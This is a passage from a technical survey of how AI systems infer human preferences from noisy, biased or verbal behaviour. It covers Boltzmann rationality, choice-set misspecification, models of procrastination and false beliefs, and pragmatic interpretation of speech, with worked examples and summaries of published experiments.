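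It agrees with what Ghosal and colleagues found earlier for simulated demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. They explained that if a person never errs, the true reward function is among those that fit best at any β, but if the person does err, its likelihood falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise report that their guarantees still hold when β is wrong, but with an extra error that grows with how suboptimal the expert is.

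Most systems still use one β for everything. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying it to give less weight to judgements that bias has probably affected. A low β makes the system infer less from every choice, but it cannot represent mistakes that consistently go in one direction. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating systematically biased people as merely noisy badly impaired the inference.

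### Turning other behaviour into choices

A reward function scores what a robot does. It has no score for a sentence, a shove or the press of a button. Jeon and colleagues bridge the gap with a grounding function ψ, which maps each option a person had to a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions for the robot. Any behaviour then becomes what they call a reward-rational choice:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ_c′ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

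If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. To handle a new kind of feedback, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done and which robot trajectories each option could lead to.

| Behaviour | Choice set | What each option maps to |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two trajectories | The two on display | Itself |
| Demonstrating a task | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
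| Pushing a robot's arm | Every displacement the person could have applied | The planned path, bent to fit the push |
| Switching the robot off | Press the button, or do nothing | Stopping there, or completing the plan |
| Rewarding or punishing | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
| Leaving a room in some state | Every state the room could have been in | The past actions that would have produced it |

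For example, a robot with an off switch is about to cross a rug to fetch something worth 4 to its owner. Either the rug does not matter, or crossing it reduces the trip's value by 6, and the robot considers these equally likely. Pressing the switch maps to the robot standing still, worth 0. Doing nothing maps to the full trip, worth 4 if the rug does not matter and −2 if it does. At β = 1, the owner presses the switch with probability 1 / (1 + e⁴), or about 2%, if the rug does not matter, and 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 88%, if it does. If the owner presses it, the robot becomes about 98% sure that the rug matters, and this will affect its behaviour long after someone switches it back on.

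Under this model, doing nothing is also evidence, and if the owner does nothing, the robot becomes 89% sure that the rug does not matter. That inference is reasonable if the owner was watching. But if the owner was in another room, doing nothing was the only option, so it is not evidence about the rug and the robot's added confidence is unjustified.

Even for a stop button, the choice set can be defined in more than one way. Jeon and colleagues compare pressing the button only with letting the robot carry on. Ghosal and colleagues assume that the person sees the robot's whole plan and picks the best moment to stop it, so a press at the fourth step also suggests that stopping at the third or fifth would have been worse.

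Corrections need a more complex grounding function. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup past a laptop, and the person pushes it 10 centimetres away. The push moves the arm at only one moment, but the robot has to evaluate an entire path. The grounding function therefore maps the push to the path closest to the original that keeps the same start and end and passes through the new point. It measures closeness so that shifting one point also shifts its neighbours, which makes the path bend smoothly.

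In a simplified case, the person can push the arm only 0, 10 or 20 centimetres. On one hypothesis, the person wants the cup as far away as possible, and the resulting paths are worth 0, 1 and 2. On the other, 10 centimetres is just right, and they are worth 0, 1 and 0. At β = 1, a push of 10 centimetres has probability 0.24 on the first hypothesis and 0.58 on the second. If the robot starts at equal odds, this push makes it 70% sure that the person does not want the cup any farther away. But the person may have stopped at 10 centimetres because the arm was heavy. The formula includes the value of the robot's path but not the effort of pushing, so the robot would still take the short push as evidence that the person wants the cup no farther away.

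The shared form lets a system multiply the likelihoods of different kinds of evidence, as with the cups of tea, and give each kind its own β. It can also help the system decide which kind to ask for. Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons later. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order depends on β, since comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are very unreliable. Jeon and colleagues add that people also choose which kind of feedback to give. Someone who switches a robot off has decided against correcting it, which suggests that a correction would not have been enough.

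In practice, researchers adapt the scheme. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments. They applied the choice model only to the relative kinds, such as comparisons and corrections, and fitted ratings directly as numbers. They treated each demonstration as preferred to random behaviour, because this worked better than comparing it with other imperfect attempts. With error-free feedback, agents trained on some types matched the expert in three environments, but in others, agents trained on the learned rewards did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Since the feedback was simulated, the experiment could not show whether real people choose from the sets the model assumes.

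### Near-duplicate options

Luce's axiom fails when options resemble one another. In the standard example, from transport economics, a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and does each half the time. The bus company then paints half its buses blue. With three options of equal reward, the formula now assigns each a probability of one third, so the predicted share of driving falls from a half to a third. A real commuter would still drive half the time and otherwise take whichever bus came first.

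A value-learning system uses the formula in reverse to infer values from choices. Because this commuter chooses the car twice as often as the red bus and twice as often as the blue one, the system infers that driving is worth ln 2, or 0.69, more than taking either bus at β = 1, even though the commuter has no such preference.

Demonstrations make the problem much larger, because most possible trajectories are slight variations on one another. Suppose a person walks home over a bridge half the time and through a park the other half. There is one route over the bridge and a hundred through the park, which differ by only a few steps. If the choice set includes all 101 routes, the system infers that the bridge is worth 4.6 more than any path through the park. Pitis considers the axiom compelling for options that are truly independent but accepts that it fails for similar ones. Economists usually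 repair the model by grouping similar options and treating the person as choosing a group first, then an option within it. But the system then needs to know which options the person regards as the same, and it may get this wrong.

### Options the person never had

A shop sells two packets of peanuts. One is cheap, dull and generously filled, and the other is expensive and flashy, with fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) use this example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* to introduce their study of wrongly assumed choice sets. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on misspecified models in IRL, describe the same error for actions. If a system wrongly believes a person could have done something,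 it may infer that they place a high value on not doing it.

Freedman and colleagues simulated a person demonstrating routes across four grids containing lava. The person always gave the best demonstration available to them, and the robot interpreted it using a different choice set. Regret is how much less reward the robot earned than it would have with the correct set, so a negative figure means the error happened to help. Each row averages 24 runs.

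| Robot's assumed choice set | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Omits some real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Omits some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Omits some and adds others | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The first two rows are mirror images, and Freedman and colleagues prove a general result behind them. Expected regret is exactly zero if the person would give the same feedback from either set and each pairing of sets is as likely as its reverse. The second condition fails for a designer whose errors all go in one direction, so the result does not cover that case.

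In the last row, regret reached 24.7 in one run. In one example, the person could show the robot only two routes, both bad, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's choice set left out the worse route and included several that were shorter and safer. The person's choice therefore looked like the worst one available, so the robot inferred that they wanted long routes through lava.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic error, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because the word "goal" suggests an ending. This ruled out a route that avoided the lava altogether, and the regret was 0.67.

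They suggest erring towards a large assumed choice set, since adding options did less harm than swapping them. If the person had at least two options of different value, adding more can never make their choice look like the worst one possible. But this advice fails in the peanut example, where the shopper saw only one packet and the larger set misleads the robot. A larger set is also likely to contain more near-duplicates, which the formula handles badly. An error in the set is easy to detect when the person does something outside it, because the robot had considered that impossible. The robot can then fall back on a safe default.

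### Whether there was a choice at all

Steinhardt and Evans imagine a system learning from a video of two pilots flying a plane. Someone attacks one of the pilots, and he hits back by reflex. They ask whether the blow should count as an action that is evidence of his values. If the system treats it as a choice between hitting and holding back, it will infer that he preferred to hit.

Adjusting β does not solve this. A low β describes someone who chooses almost at random, whereas a reflex is highly predictable and has little to do with what the person wants. The formula can represent a reflex only if the pilot's choice set contains a single option. The blow then has probability 1 under every reward function, so it carries no information about what he wants. The designer therefore has to decide, before the inference begins, whether the pilot made a choice. Many cases fall in between, such as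 a habit or a trained response that he once chose to acquire.

Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme will not fit every kind of feedback, though they apply it even to behaviour as casual as leaving shoes lined up by the door. Steinhardt and Evans warn that a system using an off-the-shelf program to label actions in video will inherit that program's assumptions about what counts as an action, a question that philosophers and neuroscientists still dispute. They argue that inverse reinforcement learning cannot learn the right answer because its data do not include the mental processes that precede the behaviour.

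## Modelling systematic mistakes: false beliefs, procrastination and short foresight

Under the noisy-rationality model, anyone with a positive β chooses the better of two options more than half the time, but some people reliably choose the worse one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. If this person takes a cigarette on 70% of the occasions when they could, the model with β = 1 implies that smoking is worth ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, more to them than abstaining. A lower β makes the inferred difference larger without changing its sign, and a longer record makes the system more confident in the wrong conclusion that the person prefers to smoke.

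*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) describes a graduate student who loses sleep to meet a deadline and then misses it. Most people would recognise the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. A model that treats mistakes as random noise assumes that errors in either direction are equally likely, so it can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it. A system can distinguish the two only if its model includes the fact that people usually underestimate.

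The remedy is to put the mistake into the planner, the function that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. Evans and colleagues describe a person by a utility function U, beliefs p about the state of the world, a noise level α (the β of earlier formulas), a discount rate k, and a type Y, which specifies whether the person discounts the future and whether they foresee the consequences. Each combination gives a probability for any sequence of actions, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

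P(U, p, Y, k, α | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, p, Y, k, α) × P(U, p, Y, k, α)

The system therefore infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. It then sums the posterior over everything except U to find out what the person wants.

### Temptation

A person who discounts hyperbolically multiplies the value of a reward by 1/(1 + kd) when it is d days away. At k = 1, they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them now. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, they prefer the $110, which is worth $3.44 to them now, while the $100 is worth $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. Such reversals never happen under exponential discounting, because each day of delay multiplies value by the same factor. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states that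 no other form of discounting rules them out.

People with the same discount curve can expect different things of themselves. Evans and colleagues distinguish naive planners, who assume they will stick to their present ranking, from sophisticated planners, who know they will not. Their example is a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Suppose doughnuts are worth 10 to a diner and the café 24, with k = 1 and each step counting as one unit of delay. The nearer doughnut branch is three steps away. The short route to the café takes six steps and passes the other branch after four, while a detour that avoids that branch takes eight.

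At the start, the café is worth 24/7, or 3.4, and the nearer doughnuts 10/4, or 2.5, so a naive diner sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, the doughnuts are worth 10 and the café, two steps farther on, only 8, so the naive diner goes in. A sophisticated diner foresees this and takes the detour, which is worth 24/9, or 2.7.

A rational diner would take neither walk. Someone who wanted doughnuts would go to the nearer branch, and someone who wanted the café would take the short route. Without a model of temptation, a system has to attribute both walks to a lot of noise. With one, it can infer from the naive diner's walk that the café is worth between 17.5 and 30 in this example. At a lower value the diner would not have set off for the café, and at a higher value the diner would not have given in to the doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model similarly infers that the diner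 prefers the café, but not by too much.

They then gave the model three episodes in which one diner ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the detour. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the diner preferred the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 54% (±7 points) thought the diner preferred the café. That range includes an even split, so the result is weak evidence that people infer a preference for the café, though it suggests they were not just counting visits. The experiment measures agreement with human observers, because the diner was invented and had no preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues make finding a better standard than human judgement a priority for later work.

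### Nine days of procrastination

Steinhardt and Evans consider a model that omits a bias affecting the same decision day after day. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Working lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a later reward of R, minus a tiny penalty for each day of delay. If she were rational, she would do the work on the first day or never, but she does it on the ninth.

Steinhardt and Evans inferred R under two models. The "Optimal" model allows only random noise, of unknown size. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning that Alice does not care enough about the paper to write it. This is because the model treats her errors as independent. If Alice cared and put off the work by mistake with probability 0.2 each day, the probability of six such mistakes in a row would be about 0.00006. When she finally does the work, the estimate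 of R jumps back to roughly where it began, because only heavy noise can explain the whole sequence, so nine days of observation provide almost no information about R.

The alternative model also allows Alice to be a hyperbolic discounter with an unknown discount rate, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that k = 1, that the reward R arrives the day after she works, and that she is naive. Working today is worth −1 + R/2 to her, and working tomorrow looks worth −1/2 + R/3, so she prefers tomorrow whenever R is less than 3. On the last day she can no longer postpone, and she works if R is more than 2. If the paper is worth two and a half times the effort to her, she therefore puts off the work until the last day and then does it, which is the behaviour observed. An assistant deciding on day six whether to remind her should do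 so, but one using the noise-only model would not.

The correction requires a discount rate, and people differ in theirs. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) infers one reward function shared by several people and a separate discount factor for each, and reports that both can be identified in many applications. One person's rate may also vary. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured discounting repeatedly and found systematic variation within individuals, so a model that gives Alice a single k is an approximation.

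### A walk to a closed café

People also act on false beliefs. Steinhardt and Evans mention someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes people know all the relevant facts will attribute the trip to another motive, such as wanting a walk.

Suppose that a person is initially equally likely to want a drink or a walk. If they want a drink, they go to the café with probability 0.9 if they think it is open and 0.05 if they know it is closed. If they want a walk, they go that way with probability 0.2. The system sees the person go to the café when it is closed. If it assumes they knew about the closure, the probability that they wanted a drink falls to 20%. If it allows an even chance that they did not know, that probability rises to 70%. The same observation also raises the probability that they did not know from 50% to 81%, so the system learns about both the belief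 and the preference.

A false belief can often explain the same choice as another bias. In another experiment, Evans and colleagues showed people the detour again, now with a closed noodle shop on the way, and did not tell them what the diner knew. Many wrote that he had been heading for the noodles and settled for the vegetarian café when he found the shop shut. People explained the detour by false beliefs or ordinary preferences more often than by temptation, and the model also ranked those explanations higher. In an earlier experiment, people knew that the diner had accurate information and had previously chosen the café, and they rated avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour.

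Conversely, the system may mistake a sensible plan for an irrational one if people know more than it assumes. An action that looks mistaken also does not always reveal which belief, if any, was false. Steinhardt and Evans note that a person who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective may think it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want its side effects. Forgetting is even harder to model, because standard models of belief assume that people update on evidence and retain what they learn. These models do not explain why someone remembers one string of characters and not another. A system that relies on them might infer that a person who keeps forgetting their passwords enjoys resetting them.

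### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

*Human irrationality*, by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan, puts many biases into one framework. It starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best total reward a person can expect from there:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

For each action a, the person adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of each possible next state s′, weights these sums by the probability of s′, and takes the action with the highest total. A planning program applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle. Changing one part of the equation gives a model of a person who plans badly in a particular way.

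| Part changed | New rule | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Better actions are only more likely | Random error |
| Probabilities | Raise each to a power n and rescale, so that at n = 2 an 80% chance counts as 94% | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities | Give more weight to outcomes with higher value | Optimism (or pessimism, with the sign reversed) |
| Reward | Compress large amounts and multiply losses by a constant | Loss aversion |
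| Sum of present and future reward | Count the most intense moment in place of the total | Neglect of duration |
| Discounting | Lower γ, plan only h steps, or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias because experimenters cannot assign a bias to a real person or look up that person's true reward function. They built 20 small random environments with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. A simulated person acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps, and a robot used exact Bayesian inference to estimate the reward function from what it saw. They scored the robot by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function.

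Given the correct model and enough data, the robot could learn better from biased people than from rational ones, whom the researchers had expected to be the easiest to learn from. This held for every bias except loss aversion, but only at certain strengths. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result doesn't show that biases usually help.

A bias can help a robot infer what someone wants. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic under one of four reward functions. With a planning horizon of seven steps, the driver behaved much the same under all four, so the robot gained only 0.3% of the information needed to tell them apart. With a horizon of three steps, a driver who cared enough about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road, while the others merged, and the robot gained half of that information. They also prove that in some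 environments rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while the behaviour of some irrational planner reveals it completely. They suggest teaching people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate tasks to robots.

The other main finding is that when the robot wrongly modelled biased people as noisily rational, its estimates could be worse than the prior. In a grid world, for example, a short-sighted person goes to a nearby reward because they have not planned far enough ahead to find a better one, and the robot infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can account for much of a bad average, but confident errors can also do harm when a system acts on its estimates.

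In many cases, the robot did better by assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength than by assuming noisy rationality. It also did better when it used one account of short-sightedness in place of another, such as a low γ for a person who in fact stopped planning after h steps. Chan and colleagues caution that the robot still needs a precise model to benefit from irrationality. Each simulated person also had only one bias, and the robot knew how the environment worked.

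### Planners that look a few steps ahead

In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) model a person who plans a few steps, carries them out and plans again. To plan, the person explores promising states until a randomly drawn search budget runs out. At any step, the person may also temporarily mistake the goal for a similar one or do something other than what they intended.

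In a test of the bounded-planning model, people watched animations of an agent making mistakes and were asked at intervals what it was trying to do. In a maze, the agent had to collect one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors, using single-use keys. In one animation, it spent a key on the first of two doors in front of the red gem without collecting the other keys it needed, and got stuck. Both the observers and the bounded-planning model inferred that it wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened. The noisy-rationality model raised its probability for the yellow gem, because that was now the only one the agent could still reach. In the other experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word and produced "paer" before correcting it to "pear". The noisy-rationality model rated "reap" as more likely, which took fewer moves to spell from "paer".

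Across 16 animations in each experiment, the model's estimates correlated at 0.87 and 0.86 with the average judgements of 18 and 27 people, higher than any alternative. Noisy rationality did slightly better on simple slips in the maze, and it also did well on planning mistakes in the block task, perhaps because undoing them took only a move or two. The researchers designed the animations themselves and fitted each model's settings to the judgements. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how people interpret mistakes, but they don't show that the model describes the mistakes people make.

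*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob et al., 2024) fits such models to people's actual behaviour, inferring how much planning a person does from routes, utterances and chess moves. The models match or outperform models of noisy rationality, and the inferred planning budgets correlate with players' skill and the difficulty of the task.

However, people may not plan equally far ahead in every situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. The method learns one reward function and several policies. Each policy adds up reward explicitly over a different number of steps (2, 3, 5 or 10 for pedestrians) and uses a rough estimate for the reward beyond that. A separate network then learns how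 much to weight each policy in each situation. Near a vehicle, the weight shifted towards policies with shorter foresight for pedestrians and longer foresight for drivers.

| Method | Pedestrian actions predicted | Highway actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
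| Direct imitation, no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The figures come from episodes that Kim and colleagues kept out of training. Letting foresight vary improved predictions of people's actions, but direct imitation still predicted them best. The learned rewards changed much less than the predictions. The correlation between the new method's rewards and those of standard IRL was about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, not far from the correlation between repeated runs of either method. Nobody knows the participants' true reward functions, so the improved predictions do not establish that the method inferred their preferences more accurately.

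### People who are still learning the task

A person may also choose badly because they have not yet found out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* uses the example of a film recommender whose user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The recommender observes what the user watches but not how much they enjoy it.

The paper considers two kinds of learner. The first, a no-regret learner, may make any mistakes at first, provided that their average shortfall compared with always making the best choice shrinks to zero. An observer can find this learner's favourite by predicting that they will repeat their last choice, but cannot in general learn anything else. For example, a no-regret learner who watches only thrillers may dislike every other genre, or may like all genres equally and have had no reason to switch.

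A Boltzmann learner chooses noisily according to its current estimates of the rewards, which converge on the truth. It keeps watching some comedies, at a rate that depends on how much it likes them. The observer can therefore infer the rewards by counting the choices and applying the noisy-rationality formula in reverse. Early experiments distort the count, but their influence fades. If the learner's accumulated error grows no faster than the square root of the number of choices, the observer's average error goes to zero.

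As in the driving task, imperfect choices reveal more than perfect ones. However, the guarantee holds only if the observer knows β and the learner ends up with perfect estimates. The paper acknowledges that this does not capture the bounded rationality of real people.

### A list with no known end

These models correct for mistakes that a researcher already knew about and wrote into the planner. Evans and colleagues write each planner as a short program, which makes adding a bias fairly easy. But even a familiar bias can have several formulas. For hyperbolic discounting, Evans and colleagues discount a reward according to its delay, whereas *Human irrationality* divides by a quantity that depends on the value of the future. A person's behaviour may not match either formula.

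There is also no general template for modelling biases. *What are biases anyway* reports many ways to construct toy examples of agents with preferences and biases, but none seemed universal, because the word "bias" covers very different kinds of mathematical objects. Alanqary and colleagues mention limits on what people can do and mistakes about how the environment works, and add that there are many other cognitive limitations. Chan and colleagues write that people exhibit a mix of irrationalities, "some yet to be discovered".

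Biases can also combine, so ten that may each be present or absent give 1,024 kinds of person, even before their strengths are set. Each bias added to the model also adds another possible explanation for the same behaviour. Alice may wait because she discounts the future, because she has the deadline wrong, because she plans only a day ahead, or because she does not care about the paper, and such explanations cannot in general be distinguished from behaviour alone. Some researchers have tried to learn the planner from data instead of listing the biases by hand. If a handwritten list omits a bias, the model treats the effects of that bias as either noise or a preference.

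## Words as evidence: literal, pragmatic and strategic speakers

People can also say what they want. The graduate student who missed a deadline could explain that the work took longer than expected, which a record of late nights would not establish. A system that uses this explanation as evidence still needs an observation model to estimate how likely the student would be to say the same thing if it were false.

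The simplest alternative is to accept whatever people say about their preferences. Christiano, in a comment on Armstrong's 2016 post, rejected this rule as giving up the Bayesian approach. The rule does not account for what the person would have said if they had wanted something else.

This omission matters even when everyone tells the truth. Suppose a user asks a booking assistant for a "cheap" hotel room. The assistant can safely conclude that price matters to the user, but the literal meaning of "cheap" doesn't show whether they also want a quiet room, since users who do and users who don't could both truthfully make the same request.

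### The Rational Speech Acts model

A user who wanted a quiet room would probably have mentioned it. The Rational Speech Acts model, which the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, turns this reasoning into a calculation with three steps. Let θ be a preference, u an utterance, and T(u, θ) a function that is 1 if u is true of someone with preference θ and 0 if it is false. Then:

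Literal listener: L₀(θ | u) ∝ T(u, θ) × P(θ)

Speaker: S₁(u | θ) ∝ exp(β log L₀(θ | u)) = L₀(θ | u)^β

Pragmatic listener: L₁(θ | u) ∝ S₁(u | θ) × P(θ)

The literal listener rules out every preference that would make the utterance false and otherwise keeps the prior. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead a literal listener to the truth. The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule with this speaker as the observation model. The speaker is the noisy-rationality model again, with utterances as the choice set and informativeness as the reward.

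Suppose the user is equally likely to want a room that is cheap or one that is cheap and quiet, and can say either "cheap" or "cheap and quiet". With β = 1, the three steps give:

| Step | Phrase | Wants cheap only | Wants cheap and quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's belief | "cheap" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Literal listener's belief | "cheap and quiet" | 0 | 1 |
| Speaker's chance of using the phrase | "cheap" | 1 | 1/3 |
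| Speaker's chance of using the phrase | "cheap and quiet" | 0 | 2/3 |
| Pragmatic listener's belief | "cheap" | 3/4 | 1/4 |

A user who wants both gives "cheap" a weight of 1/2 and the longer phrase a weight of 1, so they say "cheap" a third of the time. A pragmatic listener who hears "cheap" therefore assigns a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 3/4, to the user wanting only a cheap room.

But perhaps users say the first true thing that comes to mind. A user who wants both a cheap room and a quiet one then says "cheap" half the time, so the probability that a user who says "cheap" does not care about quiet is 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3. The pragmatic listener infers too much from the user's silence about noise, and it overstates the odds by more with each repetition. After three requests for a "cheap" room, it is 96% sure that the user does not care about quiet, when it should be 89% sure. The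 literal listener is still at 1/2, a larger error in the other direction.

The result also depends on which phrases the model includes. If the designer adds "cheap and peaceful" as a third phrase, users who want both have another way to say so, and the pragmatic listener's estimate rises from 3/4 to 5/6. Adding "inexpensive" as well brings it back to 3/4. This is the red and blue bus problem again, with synonyms. If the user did not know that hotels offer quiet rooms, they would have said "cheap" whether or not they wanted quiet, so the word carries no information about quiet and the literal listener is right.

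### What people type when they teach

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) tested a rougher version of this inference on real messages. They recruited 104 pairs of people to play a game as learner and teacher. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen, collecting coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. The teacher could see each shape's value and sent chat messages after every round. The researchers had assigned the values, so they knew what each teacher was trying to convey.

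Some messages, such as "good job", were about what the robot had just done. Others were about what it could have done ("top left would have been better") or about a feature ("yellow is bad"). Evaluations like "good job" appeared in 63% of the rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in only 6%. A program had to identify which kind of message it had received before it could learn from it.

The researchers then recruited 148 more people, each of whom taught one of three programs. The "literal" program scored how positive a message was and treated the score as a noisy measurement of the value of whatever the message referred to. The "pragmatic" program also assumed that a bare mention such as "pink circles" is a recommendation, and that features the teacher leaves out are not worth collecting. The third program was a small neural network trained on the messages from the first experiment.

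| Learner | Average score, as % of the best possible |
|---|---|
| Literal program | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic program | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The human learners had an advantage because they could also see their score. Sumers and colleagues set the strength of the two extra assumptions by hand and by searching for values that worked, rather than deriving them from a model of the speaker. The experiment is therefore good evidence that silence is informative when someone is teaching, but it does not test the Rational Speech Acts formula.

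Someone giving an order is not exactly teaching, but their wording can still reveal why they want what they ask for. Say that a user asks for "the JetBlue flight", and it happens to be expensive. From the choice alone, a system might conclude that the user likes expensive flights. The wording suggests that the airline was what mattered. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) model a speaker who partly wants the right flight now and partly wants to explain their tastes:

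P(u | θ, options) = α × P_action(u | θ, options) + (1 − α) × P_reward(u | θ)

The first term covers phrases that pick out the best available flight, and the second covers phrases that describe the reward function. The weight α measures the speaker's "nearsightedness".

"Inferring Rewards from Language in Context" presents a dataset of 2,568 utterances from 813 games in which one person had assigned preferences over eight features of flights and another person had to book for them. It tests how often a system can use the preferences it infers from these utterances to pick the best of three flights in new, randomly generated sets, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. The system was right 52.8% of the time when it used only the flights that people referred to, 57.8% when it used only their descriptions of preferences, and 59.1% when it used both. A system that knew three of the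 eight preferences perfectly and nothing about the rest would have scored 60.2%.

Wording helped most in the early rounds, because people kept mentioning the same few features while each new choice of flight gave evidence about all eight. Some requests remained ambiguous. "I like the cheap JetBlue flight" may mean that the speaker likes JetBlue, or may just identify a flight. Lin and colleagues calculate that a system which always knew whether to rely on the choice or the wording would have reached 62.9%. They also added pragmatic reasoning to the part of the model that describes preferences, but found no improvement. They tested on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had understood each other best, so the figures may be optimistic for ordinary users.

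### Speaking for today or for the future

Nearsightedness is itself something that the listener has to infer. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulate an expert who helps a novice to pick mushrooms. The expert can give an instruction ("take that one") or describe a feature ("spots are good"). They score an utterance by the rewards that the novice goes on to earn:

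U(u) = U_present(u) + (H − 1) × U_future(u)

U_present is the expected value of what the novice picks from the present patch, and U_future is that value averaged over patches the novice might see later. The horizon H is the number of patches the expert has in mind. Experts with a horizon longer than two always gave descriptions. Experts who cared only about the present patch often gave instructions or exaggerated.

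A speaker who wants exactly what the listener wants may still have a reason to say something false. Suppose that spots add 1 to a mushroom's value and that the best mushroom in a patch of three is the only spotted one. A novice who knows only the value of spots, and who chooses as noisily as in the simulations, takes the spotted mushroom 91% of the time. If an expert exaggerates by claiming that spots add 2, the novice takes it over 99% of the time. The exaggeration helps the novice with this choice but will mislead them later, and an expert with a horizon of one considers only this choice.

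A pragmatic listener who knew the expert's horizon, meaning how far ahead the expert was thinking, learned more than a literal one. But when the listener assumed a longer horizon and the expert was thinking only about the present patch, the listener took a remark about three mushrooms as a general lesson and then did worse than a literal listener. Sumers and colleagues avoided this by having the listener infer the horizon along with the rewards, which made its conclusions more cautious. The simulated experts otherwise followed the formula the listener assumed, so the result shows only that the fix works against the one error the researchers introduced.

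### Teaching, or just getting on with it

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer when a robot does not know whether a person is trying to teach it. They use "literal" differently from the Rational Speech Acts model. A literal person simply pursues their goal, and a literal robot assumes people do this, usually with some noise. A pedagogic person acts to inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes people do that.

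Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a person H and a robot R share, with a subscript of 0 for literal and 1 for pedagogic. Milli and Dragan prove that in any game with a shared payoff

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

Mistaking a pedagogic person for a literal one is never worse than mistaking a literal person for a pedagogic one. The proof combines three inequalities. The first holds because the pedagogic robot is the best possible response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. The proof doesn't assume that the person is rational, but it does assume that teaching doesn't make things worse.

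The hotel example shows what this does and does not settle. Suppose that, compared with a plain room, a quiet one is worth 7 more to users who want quiet and 3 less to users who don't, because of the price. An assistant that expects users to pick any true phrase hears "cheap", puts the chance that the user wants quiet at 1/3, and books the quiet room. An assistant that expects informative phrases puts the chance at 1/4 and books the plain one. Both book the quiet room for users who ask for it. The average payoffs, relative to always booking a plain room, are:

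| | User picks any true phrase | User favours informative phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant expects any true phrase | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Assistant expects informative phrases | 1.75 | 2.33 |

The payoffs follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, and the worse mistake is to expect informative phrases from a user who picks at random. Compared with the literal assumption, expecting informative phrases loses 0.25 with users who pick at random and gains 0.33 with informative users, so it is the better policy on average whenever more than about 43% of users are informative. The theorem guarantees that the literal assumption has the better worst case, but not that it has the better average.

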